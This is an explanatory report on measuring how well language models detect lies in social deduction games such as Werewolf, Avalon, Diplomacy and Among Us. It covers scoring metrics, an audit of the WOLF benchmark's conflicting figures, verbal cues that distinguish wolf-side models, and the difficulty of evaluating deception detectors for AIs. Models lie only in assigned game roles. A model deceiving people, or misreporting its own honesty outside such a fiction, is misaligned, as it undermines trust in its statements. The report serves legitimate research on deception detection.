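# How well language models detect lies in Werewolf, Avalon, Diplomacy and similar games

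## The games, and three ways to measure whether a player was fooled

Social deduction games are party and board games in which players hold secret roles and some must deceive the rest to win. The best known is Werewolf, or Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986 as a psychology student at Moscow State University. In recent years researchers have begun using these games with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players. The games appeal to them because players deceive each other in ordinary language and the game software records every role, so researchers can check each accusation against the truth, which they can seldom do with real scams.

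A "fooled" player may have believed a false statement, trusted the wrong person, or recognized the liar and still voted the way the liar wanted. Studies differ in which of these they measure but often call all of them deception detection, so their results are hard to compare. The rules of the games explain most of the differences.

### The rules

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the majority know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves secretly pick a player to kill. Each day the survivors talk, then vote on whom to exile. The majority wins by exiling every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up half the survivors. Most versions also give the majority a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player from the night's kill. The Seer's knowledge is reliable, but the Seer has to convince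 the others of it, and a werewolf can also claim to be the Seer.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) describes a typical version of Werewolf for language models, which runs on Kaggle's platform for contests between models. The eight players are two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers. They speak in turn for at most two rounds, then vote one after another. If the vote is tied, nobody is exiled. When a player leaves the game, everyone learns their role. If the Doctor never protects the player the Werewolves attack, the majority loses after two wrong exiles. Seven players survive the first night, the first wrong exile leaves six, the second night leaves five, and the second wrong exile leaves two Werewolves and two other players.

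This report often refers to Mini-Mafia, a four-player version of the game that Costa and Vicente (2025) introduced in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*. It has one mafioso (the werewolf), one detective (the Seer) and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The detective then knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso lies about it, and the surviving villager must decide which of them to believe.

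Avalon, the game used in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) and many other studies, is played as a series of missions. In a five-player game, three players are Good and two are Evil, and the Evil players know each other. A leader proposes a team of two or three, and everyone votes openly on it. If the vote passes, each team member secretly hands in a pass or fail card. Good players must play pass, but Evil players may play either, and one fail card is enough to fail the mission (except on the fourth mission in larger games). Good wins after three successful missions, and Evil wins after three failed missions or five rejected proposals in a row. One Good player, Merlin, knows who is Evil but has to guide the others without being obvious, because even after three successful missions, an Evil player called the Assassin can win the game for Evil by identifying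 Merlin. This requires theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe and want, including what they want you to believe.

Every player stays in an Avalon game until the end, and the missions produce hard evidence, which Werewolf mostly lacks. A failed mission proves that at least one team member is Evil, but a successful one proves little because an Evil player may pass a mission to earn trust.

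In Diplomacy, unlike the other games, players hide their intentions rather than their roles. Seven players each command a European power from 1901 onwards, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map wins. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from a second unit, often another player's. Before each move the players negotiate, mostly in private, and no promise is binding. Then they all write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Everyone knows who plays France and that France wants more supply centres, but a French player who has kept every promise for six turns may break one on the seventh. The other players therefore have to judge each promise separately instead of looking for a fixed "liar".

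Three more games appear in the literature:

- In Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf, a demon and its minions hide among the townsfolk. Some Good players receive false information from the game itself, so an honest player can say something untrue.
- In Secret Hitler a liberal majority faces a fascist minority, and elected pairs of players enact policies from a partly random draw. A player who enacts a fascist policy can therefore plead bad luck.
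- Among Us is a video game in which crewmates do chores on a spaceship while impostors kill them out of sight. The survivors then meet to compare where everyone was and vote someone off.

The other players also matter. In self-play, all the players are language models, while in mixed play, models and humans play together. Some authors use "self-play" more narrowly; Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use it to mean that one model fills all eight seats. A model that catches most liars in self-play is catching other models, whose lies may be clumsier than a person's or just different, and its score will change against better liars. Other studies give a model the transcript of a finished game. That model can judge the players, but it has no vote and nobody is trying to manipulate it in particular.

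### Judging a statement, naming the liars, acting on it

The smallest unit a researcher can score is a single utterance. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), after every public statement in a Werewolf game, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether by omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. Every other player privately records whether it seemed deceptive and gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Comparing these records measures detection statement by statement. *WOLF* points out that earlier benchmarks mostly counted wins and eliminations, which cannot show which lies anyone noticed. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) also studies individual utterances. It looks for verbal patterns in Chinese-language Werewolf, adjusting for which model spoke and at what length, and does not assess who plays best.

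The weakness of the *WOLF* procedure is that it scores observers against the speakers' own reports of their honesty. If a model misjudges or misreports its own honesty, the procedure marks a correct observer wrong. The definition of deception is also broad. It includes omission, so a Seer who withholds a result for a day counts as deceptive, even with good reason to wait.

Judging whether a statement is false differs from identifying a player's role, because Werewolves say many true things and loyal players bluff. Role identification means working out which players belong to the deceiving side, or which exact role each one holds. A player can sometimes do this from voting records and failed missions alone, without judging any statements. A player can also correctly sense that a claim is false but get the role wrong, for example by accusing a Villager who was bluffing to protect the Seer.

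Then the player has to act, by voting in Werewolf, making or voting on a proposal in Avalon, or giving orders in Diplomacy. Costa and Vicente print a sample game in which the detective truthfully names the mafioso and the villager replies that she is leaning towards believing it. She then votes to arrest the detective, and the mafia wins. If someone had asked her just before the vote whom she suspected, her answer might well have counted as a successful detection.

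A player who votes correctly can still lose, because theirs is only one of several votes. Take the first day of the eight-player game, with five loyal players and two Werewolves alive. If the Werewolves win over one loyal player, they have three votes against an innocent target. The other four loyal players can outvote them only if all four choose the same name. If only three do, the vote is tied and no one is eliminated. Players may also have good reasons to vote against their own beliefs. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that a model may work out an opponent's role and still vote for someone else to keep its cover, and that final votes in their games largely reflect conformity with the group. They also scored how precisely votes identified opponents, but the scores were too similar across models to be useful.

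A win also doesn't show that anyone detected a lie. On that same first day, a loyal player who votes at random among the other six picks a werewolf one time in three. The village may also win because the Seer used its power to learn who a werewolf was, or because a werewolf blundered. In the live tournament reported in *MINDGAMES* (2026), the rankings for a version of Mafia mostly rewarded outlasting opponents whose errors ended the game early. The paper proposes a rule of thumb: when more than roughly 30% of games contain an error and the median game stops before half its expected length, a high rank should be treated as evidence of robustness to other players' failures, not of strategic skill. In Diplomacy, a player can believe a false promise and suffer no harm because they guarded the border anyway.

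### Reading the scores

Suppose a game produces 100 statements, of which 30 are lies, and a model marks 40 of them as deceptive. The numbers are invented.

| | Marked as a lie | Let pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Truths | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The **base rate** is the share of statements that are lies, here 30%. **Precision** is the share of accusations that are right, here 20 of 40, or 50%. **Recall** is the share of lies that the model catches, here 20 of 30, or 67%. **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67), or about 0.57.

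Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (20 + 50) / 100, or 70%. A model that believed every statement would also score 70%. Such a model would have an extreme case of what psychologists call truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. A model can also score well above zero on F1 without telling lies from truths. Marking every statement as a lie gives a precision of 30%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.46.

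Precision means little without the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. A model that accuses at random is right about as often as the base rate, so a precision of 72% is far better than chance if 30% of statements are lies, but barely better if 70% are.

**AUC** avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truth, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 whatever the base rate. The table gives 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of a lie and a truth. The model marked only the lie in 1,000 of them, both or neither in 900, and only the truth in 200. The AUC is (1,000 + 450) / 2,100, or about 0.69. Graded suspicion scores produce fewer ties, but the calculation is the same. AUC measures only ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even if its threshold for accusing someone is badly set.

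The strictest common score for identifying roles is **exact match**, the share of games in which the detector names all the deceivers and nobody else. The score expected from random guessing depends on the number of candidates. In five-player Avalon, a loyal player other than Merlin knows that two of the other four players are Evil. Four people form six pairs, so a random guess names the right pair 16.7% of the time. Someone reading the transcript from outside has five candidates, who form ten pairs, so the chance is 10%. A Villager at the start of eight-player Werewolf has seven candidates and 21 pairs, so the chance is 4.8%. In Mini-Mafia there are two candidates, so a random guess is right half the time.

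The same guesser scores much higher when each accusation is scored separately. Of the six possible guesses in five-player Avalon, one names both Evil players, four name one of them, and one names neither. A player guessing at random therefore averages 50% of accusations right but only 16.7% exact matches.

The accuracy of random guessing also rises as the game goes on. If a loyal player joins a two-person mission and it fails, the partner must be Evil, so only three pairs remain and a random guess is right 33% of the time. If two other players went on the failed mission, the loyal player can rule out only the pair who stayed behind with them, which leaves five. An exact match of 30% late in the game might therefore show less skill at detecting lies than one of 25% at the start. This deduction is useful in its own right, but a player can do it without detecting any lies.

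### What a win rate contains

Many papers report only who won. A team's win rate depends on how well one side lies, how well the other detects lies, and how much the rules favour either side. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues isolated the effect of the rules by having one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats for 500 games under each of several rule sets. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of the time. Much of that came from a simple strategy in which the Seer reveals herself at once and the Doctor protects her every night. They then stopped the Doctor from protecting himself or the same player twice in a row, had ties eliminate no one, and rotated who speaks and votes first. The village's win rate fell to 56.7%, even though the model was no worse at spotting lies. Comparing win rates across papers is even riskier. Agarwal and colleagues used the same set of roles with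 different rules for debate and voting, and their Villagers won 10 out of 100 games.

A common remedy is the Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess and fitted to wins and losses. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, a player rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of the time. But a single Elo rating for a social deduction game still combines how well a model lies with how well it detects lies, along with some luck in which roles it drew. Two models could have the same rating even if one lies very well as a Werewolf but is easily fooled as a Villager, and the other is the reverse.

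Splitting the rating by side, or better by role, separates skill at detecting lies from skill at telling them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compute each model's win rate in each role, compare models only within a role, and give more weight to the roles that best distinguish the models. Over 31,472 games, the luck of having good or bad teammates should largely even out. The Villager's share of the rating comes closest to measuring detection, because a Villager has no private information beyond their own role and no secret to keep, though it also reflects the ability to persuade other players. The Seer's share depends more on passing on knowledge without attracting suspicion.

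Costa and Vicente go a step further and model the outcome as a product of separate skills. If *p* is the mafia's chance of winning, their formula is

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p* / (1 − *p*), *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing what they know, and *v* is the villager's skill at detecting. They estimate all three for each model from 14,000 games. When the mafioso and the detective are equally skilled, or when *v* is zero, *p* is one half, as it would be if the villager tossed a coin.

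The label "detection" can mislead, because *v* in this formula measures how strongly a villager responds to whichever side makes the better case. A villager with a high *v* is therefore more likely to catch a clumsy liar but also more likely to believe a skilled one. If the detective has the edge, with *m* − *d* = −1, raising *v* from 1 to 2 cuts the mafia's chance from 27% to 12%. If the mafioso has the same edge, with *m* − *d* = 1, the same increase in *v* raises the mafia's chance from 73% to 88%.

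## Judging whether a single statement is a lie

To measure lie detection separately from everything else that affects win rate, researchers can ask players to rate one statement at a time by another player, then compare the ratings with a label that records whether the statement was deceptive. Software can do most of this, but choosing the label is hard, and studies that choose it differently measure different things.

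### From a statement to a suspicion score

The *WOLF* benchmark, which Agarwal and colleagues published in December 2025, runs all of these steps inside an eight-player game of Werewolf. Before each turn, every player rates its urgency to speak from 0 to 10, and players with higher ratings tend to go first. Each remark in the debate and each explanation of a vote counts as one statement.

The speaker then labels its own statement as honest or deceptive and adds how confident it is and why. The four types of deception differ as follows:

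- An omission leaves out something relevant.
- A distortion exaggerates, plays down or reframes something true.
- A misdirection moves the conversation towards something less relevant.
- A fabrication is an invention, such as a Werewolf's report of an investigation that never took place.

The other players then give their own verdicts and suspicion scores from 0 to 1. When a model's answer is malformed, the software fills in a conservative default, so some ratings may not come from the model.

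Each observer also has a running suspicion of every other player, which the software updates after each statement:

new suspicion = 0.7 × rating of the latest statement + 0.3 × old suspicion

Suppose an observer starts with a suspicion of 0.5 and rates a player's first statement 0.9. The running suspicion rises to 0.78. If the player then says something bland that the observer rates 0.2, it falls to 0.37, below where it began. Agarwal and colleagues chose the weights so that new evidence would count heavily while the player's history prevented overreaction, but the two latest statements carry 91% of the weight, and the fourth most recent carries less than 2%. A contradiction from the first day, which a person might hold against someone for the rest of the game, soon has almost no effect on the score unless the observer considers it when rating new statements.

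### Where the labels come from

*WOLF* uses labels that speakers give their own statements. Only speakers know what they meant, so in principle their labels can distinguish lies from mistakes. Human Diplomacy players have labelled their own messages for the same reason.

But a model can misreport its own honesty, and the reports in *WOLF* look odd. Werewolves called 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), while Villagers, who were instructed to be transparent, called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%). Agarwal and colleagues explain that Villagers were admitting to hedges and cautious omissions. That may be right, but a label that covers most of what Villagers said is much broader than what most people mean by a lie.

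Asking models about their own honesty also raises a deeper problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that calling a model deceptive requires claims about what it believes and what it is trying to do. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead change what the model treats as true. They also think it unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character, as every model playing a Werewolf does, intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions within a fiction.

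A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, but a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining opens doors. An experimenter can try to tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. For example, a dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably not thinking about the owner's beliefs. Players who have to vote can mostly ignore whether a false claim was meant to deceive, since it misleads them either way. A researcher who relies on a model's self-reports can't ignore this, because those reports are about the model's intent.

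It takes less work to label statements by role, counting everything the deceiving side says as deceptive. Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, did this for their training data because few game datasets label individual messages. They trained three text classifiers on Mafia transcripts, with every utterance by a mafioso labelled a lie. The classifiers did no better than chance on individually labelled messages from human Avalon games. *Lies We Can See* (2026) makes the same assumption when annotating Among Us games. It instructs the model that codes deceptive acts to tag only impostors, which excludes crewmates' lies from the data.

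Labeling statements as true or false by the speaker's role leads to mistakes in both directions, because Werewolves often tell the truth and loyal players sometimes bluff, especially in Avalon, where they have to keep Merlin hidden.

The third option is to check each statement against the facts of the game. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, did this for videos of people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of the game in which players can end the night with a different role from the one they started with. They first wrote down every night action, so that they could reconstruct what each player knew. A language model then gave each utterance one of three labels:

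- TRUE if the speaker's private knowledge at that moment implied the statement
- FALSE if it implied the opposite
- NEUTRAL if it settled nothing either way

Under this rule, an honest mistake is not a lie, and a player's role alone does not determine whether a statement is a lie. Human checkers who reviewed a sample of the utterances agreed with the model's labels 96.6% of the time.

The drawback is that most talk in the game counted as NEUTRAL, because questions, guesses and opinions contain nothing to check. If a werewolf who knows that Anna is innocent says he has a bad feeling about her, the rule does not count this as a lie, even if the remark gets Anna exiled.

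In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 as every player and sorted the deceptive utterances by type. Equivocation, meaning vague or hedged talk that is technically true but misleading, made up 91.2% of them, while outright falsehoods made up 2.2%. If other models behave like this, checking only whether statements are true will miss nearly all of the deception in games between models. But these figures come from one older model, and Gemini assigned the categories. On a trial sample of 50 utterances, two human coders agreed only 73% of the time.

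*Telling FIBS* (2026) labels each statement from an Among Us game between models with the speaker's side and, separately, whether the statement was false given what the speaker knew. A judge model assigns the second label in two passes, and the dataset keeps only the cases where both passes agree. It excludes statements that mislead without asserting anything false. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to stage all 1,616 crewmate lies in the dataset by replaying situations with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood. In *WOLF*, by contrast, Villagers called most of their own statements deceptive. The games and models differ, but so does what counts as deception, and a detector's score on one paper's labels is a poor guide to its score on the other's.

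### Auditing the *WOLF* results

Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games played by a model they do not name. They report that observers had a precision of 71–73%, caught 48% of deceptive statements overall, and gave the right verdict 52% of the time. They conclude that models detect lies only moderately well but improve as a game goes on because suspicion of Werewolves rises.

Those percentages do not match the counts printed beside them. Across all observers, the results table lists 702 deceptive statements correctly flagged, 526 missed, 213 honest statements wrongly flagged and 270 correctly judged honest. Each observer's judgment is counted separately, so a statement with five observers counts five times. The right-hand column below shows the score an observer would have gotten on the same cases by calling every statement deceptive.

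| | As printed | Recomputed from the counts | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| Precision | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| Recall | 48% | 57% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The reported overall recall of 48% is below the 51% to 61% range for individual roles, which is impossible if the overall figure pools all the cases. The reported figures may instead be averages over games, which would weight the cases differently, but the precision and recall for each role match the pooled counts.

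The corrected precision of 77% is only about five percentage points higher than random flagging would achieve, because 1,228 of the 1,711 judgments (72%) concern statements that their speakers called deceptive. The observers are also much less accurate than an observer who flags every statement would be.

AUC, which the base rate doesn't affect, ranged from 0.55 to 0.58 depending on the role, only a little above guessing. The suspicion scores were worse still as probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a suspicion score and the truth (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest), so lower is better. Agarwal and colleagues report Brier scores between 0.26 and 0.29 for the observers, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

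These accuracy figures probably rest on only about 324 statements, or ten games' worth of talk, but the reported totals conflict. The abstract gives 7,320 statements, while Agarwal and colleagues' abstract for the workshop version gives 7,230. The body of the paper gives an average of 32.4 statements per game, which would make 3,240 over 100 games, but then puts the total at 324. The table of results by role also adds up to 324, but the table of deception types adds up to 710. The number of judgments, 1,711, makes 324 more plausible than 7,320. It would mean about five observers judged each statement, which is reasonable for an eight-player game in which players keep dying, whereas a total of 7,320 would mean only one judgment for every four statements.

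The reported share of deceptive statements varies just as much. Werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns according to the abstract, but in 76% of their statements according to the results by role. For all players together, the share is 69% in the text, 73% in the results by role and 40% in the table of types.

The claims about types of deception fare worst. Agarwal and colleagues write that omissions often slip by and that observers flag fabrications more reliably. Their table has the opposite pattern:

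| Speaker's own label | Statements | Share of observers who flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 129 | 57.5% |
| None (honest) | 426 | 51.4% |
| Misdirection | 51 | 45.5% |
| Fabrication | 28 | 40.1% |
| Distortion | 76 | 35.5% |

Observers flagged fabrications less often than honest statements, though 28 fabrications are too few to say much. Across all four deceptive types, weighted by the number of statements in each, an average of 48% of observers flagged a deceptive statement, compared with 51% for an honest one, so on these numbers they did slightly worse than chance.

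The finding about time is no more reliable. Agarwal and colleagues report that suspicion of Werewolves rises from about 52% to 62% over a game, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor stays around 45%. But at the end of the game, Villagers' average suspicion of Werewolves was 46%, lower than their suspicion of the Seer (54%) or the Doctor (52%). Averaged over all statements, the Doctor was the most suspected role, at 61%. Agarwal and colleagues say they have released their logs, so someone could check which numbers are right.

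The observers could probably tell deceptive statements from honest ones a little better than chance, although the table of types shows no such ability. According to the counts, they flagged 57% of the statements that speakers called deceptive and 44% of those that speakers called honest. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUC is the average of the share of lies caught (57%) and the share of truths let pass (56%), which comes to 0.565. That falls inside the range that Agarwal and colleagues calculated separately from the suspicion scores. These results cover only one unnamed model and measure its agreement with speakers' own labels, so they are weak evidence about how well language models in general detect lies.

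### Verbal cues in Chinese Werewolf

If liars talk differently from honest players, a program could detect them from their words alone, without asking players what they think. *Tells of a Lying Machine* looks for these differences in 5,404 daytime speeches from 150 Chinese-language games, played by 12 models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each 12-player game sets three ordinary wolves and a "wolf king", who can shoot another player when he dies, against four ordinary villagers and four loyal players with special powers.

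The researchers built a dictionary with 12 categories of words, such as expressions of certainty or aggression, and counted how often each category occurred per 100 words, adjusting for model and length. They first compared the whole wolf side with the whole loyal side. They then compared only ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers, because a Seer who reports inspections uses different words from a villager for reasons unrelated to honesty.

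The table shows eight of the categories. A positive number means the wolf side used more words in that category. The last column converts the study's measure of overlap between the two groups into an AUC, without the adjustments for model and length.

| Category | Whole sides | Ordinary wolves and villagers only | AUC, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional intensification | +0.145 | +0.139 | 0.57 |
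| References to others | +0.141 | +0.147 | 0.55 |
| Certainty | +0.079 | +0.074 | 0.52 |
| Uncertainty | +0.081 | +0.072 | 0.51 |
| Hedging | +0.065 | +0.059 | 0.51 |
| References to self | +0.030 | +0.036 | 0.51 |
| Negation | +0.034 | +0.015 (not significant) | 0.49 |
| Aggression | −0.066 | −0.122 | 0.44 |

Most of the cues still hold under the restriction, though negation becomes a weaker one. Wolves sound less aggressive than villagers, and that gap nearly doubles. Wolves also use more words expressing both certainty and uncertainty, so liars don't simply sound too sure of themselves or too evasive.

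All the differences are small. For emotional intensification, +0.139 means about one extra dictionary hit in every 720 words, and speeches are much shorter than that because the platform cuts each one off at 240 Chinese characters. A listener who ranked speeches by this cue alone would put a random wolf above a random villager 57% of the time.

Even that cue depends on a single word. The researchers removed each of the 13 keywords for emotional intensification in turn. Removing *tai*, which means "too", cut the difference from +0.139 to +0.002, while removing any other keyword hardly changed it. One wolf used *tai* to argue about evidence rather than to express emotion, calling two matching inspection reports too much of a coincidence. When people rated the emotion in a sample of speeches, their ratings barely correlated with the dictionary score (0.16).

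Human raters found clearer differences in behaviour. Three Chinese speakers who knew the game scored 392 speeches from 0 to 3 on several traits without knowing who had spoken. After the same adjustments, wolves scored 0.42 points higher on overexplaining their innocence or logic, 0.32 higher on presenting themselves as trustworthy, 0.26 higher on talking about themselves and 0.19 higher on emotional emphasis. The raters agreed closely with one another. They found no reliable difference in overconfident claims or empty appeals to loyalty. The researchers had picked the first four traits because they had already separated the sides in an earlier round scored by language models, so differences of this size may not appear in new games.

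The study then gave single speeches to five language models and asked which side the speaker was on. Half of the 480 speeches came from ordinary wolves and half from ordinary villagers, so guessing would score 50%. The five models scored between 53% and 61% without examples, and between 61% and 70% when given two labelled speeches per side, taken from other games by the same speaking model.

Without examples, the judge gpt-oss-120b recognized only 15% of the wolf speeches, because it assigned nearly every speech to the loyal side. With two examples per side, it recognized 41%. Some of its failure therefore came from a tendency to label speeches loyal, much like truth bias, and a little information about how a particular model talks as a wolf partly corrected it. Players in an ordinary game rarely have labelled speeches from their opponents' past games, but they do have the rest of the conversation,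 which the judges did not see.

### Whether a cue reveals the lie or the job

These comparisons are between wolves' speeches and villagers' speeches, and none of them involved checking whether a speech was true. The speeches could differ for reasons other than lying, because a wolf knows who his teammates are, needs the village to exile someone else, and may spend more of the game defending himself. Overexplaining could be a sign of lying, but it could equally be how any player responds to an accusation. If it is, and wolves are accused more often, they will overexplain more than villagers even in speeches where they say nothing false. The study adjusted for model and length, but not for whether the speaker had been accused.

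A text classifier can tell players apart accurately by what their roles lead them to talk about, without detecting lies. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, a simple classifier told wolf-side speeches from those of ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same kind of classifier told loyal players with special powers, such as the Seer or a guard, from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although both groups are on the honest side. Both figures are probably too high, because speeches from the same game could appear in both training and testing.

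*WOLF* reports a milder example of the same problem. Observers' average suspicion of the Seer was 57% before it revealed what it had learned and 49% afterwards. They suspected the Doctor more when a protection failed (62%) than when it succeeded (54%). Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the roles, since a Seer has to withhold information for a while and a Doctor often has no public proof of its actions. Observers who treat reticence as a sign of deceit will end up suspecting the Seer and the Doctor, their most useful allies.

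The Chinese study also included an experiment to test how the role alone affects a model's speech. Six models each wrote speeches for 200 moments at which a villager had spoken, with the same preceding conversation in every condition. In one condition the model was an ordinary villager, and in another it was a wolf told to speak as a villager would. The wolf speeches contained more words of certainty (+0.164) and more emotional intensification (+0.095), though the second difference again disappeared when *tai* was excluded. Wolves had been less aggressive than villagers in real games, but aggression did not change reliably in the experiment. This suggests that wolves' milder tone in real games comes from something the prompt left out, perhaps their knowledge of who their teammates are or the history of the game. The extra certainty does seem to come from being assigned the wolf role, but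 the prompt changed the model's identity and its goal together, and nobody checked whether the speeches contained lies.

A cue can also be real but too rare to help a voter. In the Among Us games of Milkowski and Weninger, 1.7% of impostors' utterances and 0.5% of crewmates' were assertions, denials or explanations. Nearly all the others, on both sides, were suggestions or requests about what to do next. The difference between impostors and crewmates is statistically reliable, but a crewmate who waited for an assertion, denial or explanation before accusing anyone would ignore more than 98% of what impostors say. The percentages are also uncertain, because Gemini, which categorized the utterances, gave an utterance the same category in all three of its runs only 41% of the time.

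The problem also occurs outside games. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a study of deceptive writing across languages, concludes that text classifiers seem to succeed when surface patterns in a dataset happen to match its deception labels. The assigned roles in a social deduction game produce such patterns in every match.

A fairer test would compare true and false statements by players with the same role, so that only honesty varies. The two-part labels in *Telling FIBS* make that comparison possible for Among Us. But its crewmates almost never lied unless instructed to, so a detector trained on their lies might learn to recognize text written under that instruction, which is another surface pattern that coincides with the label.

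## Working out hidden roles from votes, missions and talk

In Avalon, roles can be inferred from votes, proposed teams and mission results as well as from what players say. In *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) had language models use the chat so far and the state of the game to estimate how likely each player is to hold each role. One way to do this is to list every possible assignment of roles, remove those that contradict the evidence, and work out how likely each remaining assignment is.

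### Crossing out pairs

Suppose you are a Good player with no special knowledge in a five-player game, and the other players are A, B, C and D. Two of them are Evil, so there are six possible pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Each player appears in three of the six, so before the first mission each is 50% likely to be Evil.

A and B go on the first mission and it fails, so C and D can't be the Evil pair. If the other five pairs are equally likely, A has a 60% chance of being Evil, because A is in three of them (AB, AC and AD). B's chance is also 60%. C and D are in two pairs each, so each has a 40% chance.

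You join A and C on the second mission, which takes three players, and it fails too. You played pass, so A or C must be Evil, which rules out the pair BD. Four pairs remain: AB, AC, AD and BC. A is now 75% likely to be Evil, B and C 50% each, and D 25%.

The percentages for single players don't show how the players' roles depend on one another. After the first failure, A and B were each 60% likely to be Evil. The chance that both were Evil was 20%, because AB was one of five equally likely pairs. Multiplying their individual percentages would wrongly give 36%. Identifying both Evil players therefore requires comparing pairs.

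Some failed missions don't help you narrow down the suspects. If A, B and C fail a mission without you, you can't rule out any pair, because D is the only other player, so every pair includes A, B or C.

### When Evil players pass missions

The calculation above gives each remaining pair equal weight. That is correct if Evil players sabotage every mission they join.

Suppose instead that each Evil player on a team plays fail with probability *q*, independently of the other. A team with one Evil player then fails with probability *q*, and a team with two fails with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)², which equals *q*(2 − *q*). After A and B fail the first mission, the pair AB should therefore count 2 − *q* times as much as each of the other four, which gives

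P(A is Evil) = (4 − *q*) / (6 − *q*)

If *q* is 1, this is 60%, as before. If *q* is one half, it is 64%, so the assumption makes little difference here. Two Evil players on the same team might also both hold back, each expecting the other to sabotage. If that made AB half as likely as a lone saboteur to produce a failure, A's probability would drop to 56%.

The assumption matters much more when a mission succeeds. Say A and B fail the first mission, but the second, with A, C and you, succeeds. If Evil players always sabotage, A and C must be Good, so B and D are certainly Evil. If they sabotage only half the time, the sum looks like this:

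| Evil pair | Chance that A and B fail | Chance that A, C and you succeed | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 25% |
| AC | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 8% |
| AD | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 17% |
| BC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 17% |
| BD | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 33% |
| CD | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

BD is still the best guess, but it is wrong two times in three. B is 75% likely to be Evil, A and D are each 50% likely, and C is 25% likely.

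A real player doesn't know *q*, and it changes during the game. An Evil player can let the first mission succeed and still win the missions, but once Good has two successes, a third wins the missions for Good. The arithmetic is easy for a computer, and the system in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* uses a separate probability model for it.

### Adding talk from unreliable speakers

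Players can treat a statement or a vote like a mission result, by asking how likely it would be under each remaining pair. This is difficult because the answer depends on the speaker's role, which is also unknown. Even a proven lie doesn't reveal that role, since both sides may lie, as Clay and colleagues note.

In the earlier example, five pairs remained, with equal weights, after A and B failed the first mission. At that point, C accuses A. The table gives invented probabilities of that accusation under each pair, first for a game in which Good players are only slightly better than guessing, then for one in which they are usually right.

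| Evil pair | What it means for C and A | Good players nearly guessing | Good players usually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | C is Good, A is Evil | 50% | 80% |
| AC | Both are Evil | 10% | 10% |
| AD | C is Good, A is Evil | 50% | 80% |
| BC | C is Evil, A is Good | 60% | 60% |
| BD | Both are Good | 30% | 10% |

A's updated probability of being Evil is the sum of the chances for the pairs that include A, divided by the total for all five pairs. If Good players are nearly guessing, that is (50 + 10 + 50) / 200, or 55%, slightly lower than the 60% before the accusation. B's probability rises from 60% to 70%, because an Evil C would gain most by accusing A if A were innocent, in which case B must have sabotaged the mission. If Good players are usually right, the same accusation raises A's probability to 71%.

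A listener who simply believes or ignores C will get both cases wrong. The right response depends on how well Good players reason and on what an Evil C would want to achieve. Votes raise the same problem. An Evil player knows which teams contain an Evil partner, and his votes reflect that knowledge. But he also knows that everyone can see his votes, so he may vote against his partner's team to look independent.

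### Beliefs about what others want you to believe

The chances for an Evil C in the table come from reasoning about C's motives. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two levels of this reasoning in *AVCORP*. A first-order belief is about what another player believes, such as "C thinks A sabotaged the mission". A second-order belief, in their usage, is about what the player wants the listener to believe and why, such as "C wants me to blame A, because C's partner B did it". They argue that a deceiver models the target's beliefs, so a detector has to model how the deceiver is trying to change them.

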